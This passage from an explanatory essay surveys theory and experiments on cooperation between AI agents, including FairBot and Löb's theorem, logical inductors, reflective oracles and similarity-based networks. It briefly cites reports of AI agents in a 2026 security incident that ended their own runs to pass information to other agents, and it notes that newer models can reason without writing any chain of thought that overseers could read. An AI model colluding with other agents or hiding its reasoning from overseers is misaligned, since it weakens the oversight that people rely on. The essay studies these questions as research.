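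The agents need to trust the wrapper and whatever certifies their declarations, but they don't need to verify each other, recognise similar text or have cooperative habits. *Axiom-Audited Trustworthy Formalization of Game-Theoretic Commitment in Lean*, which appears to describe the same construction, makes a single trust assumption, that the certificate faithfully reflects what an agent intends. Lean can check what follows from this assumption, but not whether a real certificate satisfies it. Ondras sketches how secure hardware might help, but only at the level of design. The theorems are about the wrapper and don't show how language models would use it.

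### Which predictions have these experiments tested?

The prose tournament comes closest to testing the prediction that conditional cooperators do better than unconditional players when strategies are readable. All seven conditional strategies outscored both Generous and Selfish. The code prediction test checks the more basic question of whether models can extract useful information from a program at all. The experiment in which agents rewrote their programs in response to each other partly tests stability, but ten stages are far too few to establish an equilibrium.

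These experiments have tested neither Löbian cooperation between players that really search for proofs nor the predicted threshold at which partial transparency makes cooperation possible. Duclaux and colleagues expect greater transparency to increase cooperation between the most advanced language models too, but their evidence comes from a table of eight small programs.

They also point to reports from August 2026 about AI agents involved in a security incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some agents ended their own runs to obtain information for others, although this seemed against their individual interests. The agents were clearly cooperating, but this alone doesn't show whether they had predicted each other's conduct, recognised similar agents or simply learned to help with a shared task.

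A direct test would have the same models play a single round with their opponent's strategy hidden, partly visible or fully visible. Some visible strategies should cooperate but be worded in unfamiliar ways, and others should defect but resemble the model's own strategy. If models cooperated just as often when the strategy was hidden, their cooperation would probably be habit. If they cooperated with the unfamiliar cooperators and defected against the familiar-looking defectors, that would be good evidence that they were responding to what the strategies do.

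## Which results carry over to systems that learn?

FairBot follows a rule that its designer wrote and anyone can read. A trained neural network's rules instead come from a training process, which adjusts the network's weights, often billions of numbers, until its outputs score well. The theorems about FairBot assume that each agent can reason from an exact description of the other, has a proof system that proves only truths, provably acts on what it proves, and has a large enough proof budget. Trained networks meet some of these conditions much better than others.

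### Networks as opponents

A network's weights, the program that runs them and any random numbers it uses together determine its output on a given input. The claim that the network answers "cooperate" on that input is therefore about a finite calculation, and running the network proves it. But other agents rarely have the weights. As Duclaux and colleagues point out, they can often only query the network, or may know little more than which company made it.

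Having the weights might not help much either. Levine writes that even the engineers who design today's systems often can't follow their reasoning without reading the chain of thought, the text a model writes while working on a problem. Investigators of the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 relied on such text. Newer models can increasingly reason without writing anything down, which leaves no text to read. The size of the weights is also a problem. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) notes that if two networks read each other's weights, at least one must take an input as large as itself, but most successful networks are far larger than their inputs.

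Soundness is easier to arrange, because a designer can put an ordinary proof checker between the network and its actions, as in the AI proof pipeline. The network's errors then lead to missed proofs rather than false ones.

This arrangement also supplies an explicit decision rule for other agents to reason about. In a bare network, only training connects the network's conclusions to its actions. Engineers can try to change its behaviour by altering its internal signals as it runs (activation steering), but Levine describes this as often brittle and unreliable.

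Nobody has given an explicit number of symbols that is enough for two FairBots to cooperate, so it is unknown whether any real system has a large enough budget.

### Finding proofs and stating claims

AI provers have made proofs much easier to find, and AI agents wrote most of the Lean code that verifies bounded FairBot's cooperation. But replacing FairBot's search with an AI prover, even a good one, would break a step in the argument. Löb's theorem needs the premise "if a short proof of cooperation exists, both agents cooperate". FairBot satisfies it because it checks every string up to its limit. An AI prover tries only the strings that look promising, and might miss a proof that exists. Its opponent would have to prove that it won't, which is hard to do for a neural network. A FairBot that used the AI prover would still be unexploitable, but mutual cooperation would no longer be guaranteed.

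Better provers also do little to help people specify what they want proved. In the toy game, "cooperate" is one of two possible outputs. For a model that negotiates a contract or writes software, someone would have to define which of its countless outputs count as cooperation in which situations. Verification tools can prove some narrow properties of networks, for example that no slight change to the pixels of a particular image will change a classifier's label, but nobody has a comparably exact definition of "deals honestly with its partner".

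Levine illustrates the danger with a hypothetical tool for proving inequalities, which returns a correct formal proof of a weaker statement than the mathematician intended. The proof checker can't detect this error. An agent that cooperated because of such a proof would be exploitable even though its proof system was sound.

### Prices instead of proofs

Several theories drop the requirement of proof and let agents learn what to expect. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats each arithmetical sentence as a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. The share's price on day *n* is the agent's probability for the sentence on that day. A slow process lists theorems over time. The agent is a logical inductor if no trader whose strategy runs in polynomial time can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount.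 The paper gives an algorithm that produces such prices by simulating the traders and setting each day's prices so that their combined trades can gain almost nothing.

Logical inductors are good at predicting that FairBotₖ defects against DefectBot, which PrudentBot has trouble doing. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if a polynomial-time program can write out a sequence of theorems, the price of the *n*th theorem on day *n* approaches 1, however long its proof is. FairBotₖ's defection is a theorem for every *k*, so a logical inductor learns to expect it by day *k*. If PrudentBot used prices for its second test, it wouldn't need a short failure certificate, and the open question about the length of consistency proofs wouldn't matter.

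The inductor also learns to assign high probability to the claim that no search of any reasonable length will find a contradiction in PA. But the probability it assigns to PA's consistency stays strictly between 0 and 1, even in the limit, so it never rules out the possibility that height 0 represents, which is that PA is inconsistent. An agent that acts on probabilities can tolerate this.

A logical inductor can assign prices to sentences about its own prices without contradiction. Suppose a friend with a precise brain scanner asks what probability you give the claim "at 10 tomorrow, you will give this claim a probability below 80 per cent". If you become confident that the claim is true, it becomes false, and if you become confident that it is false, it becomes true. A logical inductor's prices for a sequence of such sentences converge to 0.8, so closely that no efficient trader can tell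 whether a price will fall above or below it.

Logical inductors also have a form of self-trust. Roughly, if the inductor supposes that it will later give A a probability above p, it now gives A a probability of at least about p. This resembles the principle □A → A, which a proof-based parent needs but can't have. Self-trust must have exceptions, though. For the sentence "my later probability for this sentence will be below 0.5", a later probability of 0.5 or more would make the sentence false, so supposing such a probability is a reason to disbelieve the sentence. The theorem allows for these cases by slightly blurring the threshold, so the inductor trusts its later probabilities in general but can still differ from them on paradoxical sentences.

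The theorem about a logical inductor's own later beliefs only partly removes the Löbian obstacle. It doesn't cover the actions of a different successor, and it holds only in the limit. One could replace all the prices on day 23 with nonsense and the sequence would still satisfy the definition of a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues state that logical inductors are not for practical use.

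FairBot's cooperation doesn't carry over as well. Suppose two agents consult the same inductor, and each cooperates on day *n* if the price of "the other agent cooperates on day *n*" is above 0.5. Both cooperate if the prices are near 1 and defect if they are near 0. The prices are accurate either way, so traders can't profit, and the definition of an inductor doesn't seem to favour cooperation. Löb's theorem guarantees that two FairBots cooperate, but it has no obvious substitute when agents rely on prices.

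### Oracles that answer at random

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) avoids contradictions by randomising. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "does program M output 1 with probability greater than p?", where M may consult the same oracle. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p, and it may answer at random if the probability is exactly p. For example, a program might ask whether it will output 1 with probability greater than 0.5, then do the opposite of the oracle's answer. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 0.5, so both answers are allowed.

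Fallenstein and colleagues use the oracle to build agents that follow causal decision theory, which compare what each of their actions would cause with everything else held fixed. When these agents play each other, they always reach a Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing only its own strategy. Every Nash equilibrium also corresponds to some reflective oracle. In matching pennies, which has no equilibrium between deterministic modal agents, these agents reach the usual solution, in which each tosses a fair coin.

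In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection, so these agents defect. One could write a FairBot that queries the oracle about whether its opponent cooperates with probability greater than 0.5. Two FairBots playing each other have three consistent outcomes, in which they cooperate with probability 0, 0.5 or 1, and each outcome belongs to a different reflective oracle. As with prices, self-reference no longer causes a contradiction, but nothing selects the cooperative outcome.

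Reflective oracles are more useful for learning about other learners. An agent that uses Bayes' rule can learn to predict an opponent only if its initial beliefs give some probability to the opponent's actual strategy, a condition known as a grain of truth. This condition is hard to meet because each agent's best strategy depends on its initial beliefs. If one agent adds the other's strategy to its list of possibilities, its own best strategy may change, and the other agent's list may not include the new one.

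*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses reflective oracles to construct a set of strategies that meets the condition, and players who use it eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium. Some of these oracles are limit-computable, meaning an algorithm can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, though no one can generally tell when it has settled. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls the resulting agents an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach, mainly because they can run for any length of time and their approximations improve the longer they run. But all the players must use the same oracle, an assumption that *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* describes as hard to justify.

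### Learning which promises to believe

Probabilities alone also don't determine how an agent should choose its actions. *Embedded Agency* points out that if an agent knows it won't take the ten-dollar bill, calculating the expected payoff of taking it means dividing by zero. An agent that bases its decisions on a logical inductor has a similar problem unless it sometimes acts at random. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) therefore avoids estimating the payoffs of actions that the agent doesn't take.

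Their agent faces a long series of decisions and consults many simple hypotheses, each of which recommends an action and promises a reward. On average, the agent must not expect more reward than it gets. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent expects, the agent must keep testing it by following its advice, and may go on rejecting it only if the rewards in those tests fall short of its promises. One way to build such an agent is to auction each decision among the hypotheses. The winner pays the reward it promised and receives the actual reward, so a hypothesis that promises too much runs out of money.

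In a repeated choice between five and ten dollars, the hypothesis "take the 10 and get 10" is correct every time the agent tests it, so the agent learns to take the 10. A spurious proof can't permanently keep the agent from taking the 10, because the agent has to test the claim. The agent also learns to take only the second box in a repeated Newcomb's problem.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two such agents can learn to cooperate, even though each cares only about its reward in the current round. This happens only if, when one agent tests defection, the other usually defects too, so that "defect and get 3" usually fails when tested. But Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the agents can also converge to almost any other pattern of play that gives each more than it could guarantee itself, including patterns that reward the two very unequally. Cooperation is possible, as in Tennenholtz's theorem,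 but not assured. More conventional methods that minimise regret, the gap between the rewards received and those of the best alternative, always end in defection.

### Networks that see only a similarity score

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* removes the need to read the opponent. Each player submits a policy, and before acting, each policy receives a single number that measures how differently the two policies make the decision at hand. A trusted mediator might supply this number.

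In the simplest version, a policy is a threshold, and a player cooperates if the number they see is at most their threshold. The number is the gap between the two players' thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1. If both players choose a threshold of 1, both always cooperate. Suppose one player lowers theirs to 0.9. The gap is now 0.1, so this player defects 20 per cent of the time and the opponent defects 10 per cent of the time. If defecting gains a player 1 point and the opponent's defection loses them 3, the player gains 0.2 and loses 0.3, so the change leaves them worse off. With the earlier payoffs, where the opponent's defection loses them 2 points, the gain and loss are equal, so mutual cooperation is only barely an equilibrium. Mutual defection is also still an equilibrium.

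With a suitable measure of difference, a similarity score can support every outcome in which each player gets at least their threat point. The proof uses a score of 0 if the opponent submitted exactly the expected policy and 1 otherwise, which is essentially CliqueBot, except that the players don't compare the files themselves. More natural measures give a stronger result for symmetric games like the Prisoner's Dilemma. If copies always look at least as similar as anything else and a few other conditions hold, any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on gives both players the same payoff, whereas full transparency also allows unequal payoffs.

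The experiments used a harder Prisoner's Dilemma in which neural networks had to learn complicated functions to cooperate or defect. Mutual cooperation gave each network a payoff of −1, and mutual defection gave each −5. The networks took turns training, each adjusting to do better against the other's current version. In 26 runs that started from random networks, they generally ended up defecting, with an average payoff of −5.26. Another 28 runs started from networks that had each been trained separately to do well against both exact copies of itself and random opponents. In 26 of these runs, the networks still cooperated partially after training against each other. The average payoff over all 28 was −2.77, a little more than halfway from mutual defection to mutual cooperation.

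The networks cooperated almost fully after the preliminary training, then quickly lost some of that cooperation. Learning to cooperate from scratch is hard because "cooperate with similar opponents" helps only if the opponent already follows a similar rule. The results show that ordinary training can partly preserve this kind of cooperation, but not that ordinary training would discover it. The method also lacks FairBot's guarantee against exploitation, because a policy can look similar and still defect more often.

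### Agents that predict themselves

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), a theoretical paper from Google, replaces the similarity score with something agents can infer. A standard Bayesian agent has beliefs about its environment and treats its own behaviour as separate. The paper's agents have beliefs about universes that include themselves, so they predict their own actions as well as what they will observe. If such an agent thinks its opponent works much as it does, then imagining its own cooperation makes it expect cooperation from the opponent with higher probability, and it cooperates against an exact copy of itself.

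This kind of similarity is common among AI systems, since many agents are instances of the same base model. Meulemans and colleagues also show that an agent that prefers simple explanations expects some similarity from the start, because a universe with two similar agents takes less information to describe than one with two unrelated agents.

If the agents' beliefs contain a grain of truth, their play approaches an equilibrium in which each does nearly as well as it can according to its own beliefs. Meulemans and colleagues satisfy this condition with an idealised predictor, an alternative to reflective oracles, that can reason consistently about other agents that use it. The agents still treat their own actions as evidence, so they inherit the problems of evidential decision theory, such as the smoking lesion. The theory reproduces cooperation between similar agents, but FairBot could also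 cooperate with an opponent built quite differently.

### Are toy models evidence?

Defenders of idealised models usually argue that the models aid understanding and engineering, not that real systems resemble them. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant discuss AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal learner that considers every computable environment. No computer can run AIXI, but they feel that they understand how it works, and they want to understand agents that are part of their environment equally well. Garrabrant and colleagues add that uncomputable theories of prediction have inspired practical methods that combine many predictors. They expect that engineers who can relate their approximations to an algorithm with known properties will build more reliable systems.

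In the 2016 blog post *Abstract open problems in AI alignment, v.0.1*, Critch argues that a method which works well but resists mathematical analysis doesn't help much with safety, because people can then only find out whether a powerful system is safe by testing it. Critch sees logical induction as one step towards realism and proposes that the next be a theory for fixed hardware, such as one gigabyte of memory. Levine calls the FairBot theorem a "proof of concept", a claim about what is possible rather than what is likely. Fallenstein defended exact models on the grounds that they expose hidden assumptions.

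The sceptical view predates these logics. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, discuss the practice of designing an agent that would be rational if computation took no time, then approximating it. They suspect, without claiming a proof, that such designs may be poor starting points for finding the best program a real machine can run. One example is the Prisoner's Dilemma with a fixed number of rounds, where agents without computational limits can only defect in equilibrium, but memory limits can change the result. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer reply that the best program for a given machine is generally hard to design, and that the designer may face the same paradoxes as the agent. Within research on program games, *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* raises the narrower objection that full transparency is rare and that networks struggle to learn from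 it.

FairBot's cooperation doesn't depend on infinite computation, since Critch proved a bounded version. It does depend on exact proof and exhaustive search, because agents that use prices or oracle answers can settle on defection just as consistently. The theorem is good evidence that agents with different code can cooperate safely in a single round, but weak evidence that trained systems will do so. The networks that defected without special preparation are evidence that they won't.

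The Löbian obstacle looks more like a product of the idealisation, since much of it comes from requiring an agent to have a proof before it acts. The exact model still helped identify that requirement as the cause. The obstacle would return in a real system if its developers let it replace itself only after proving, in its own theory, that everything its successor proves is true.
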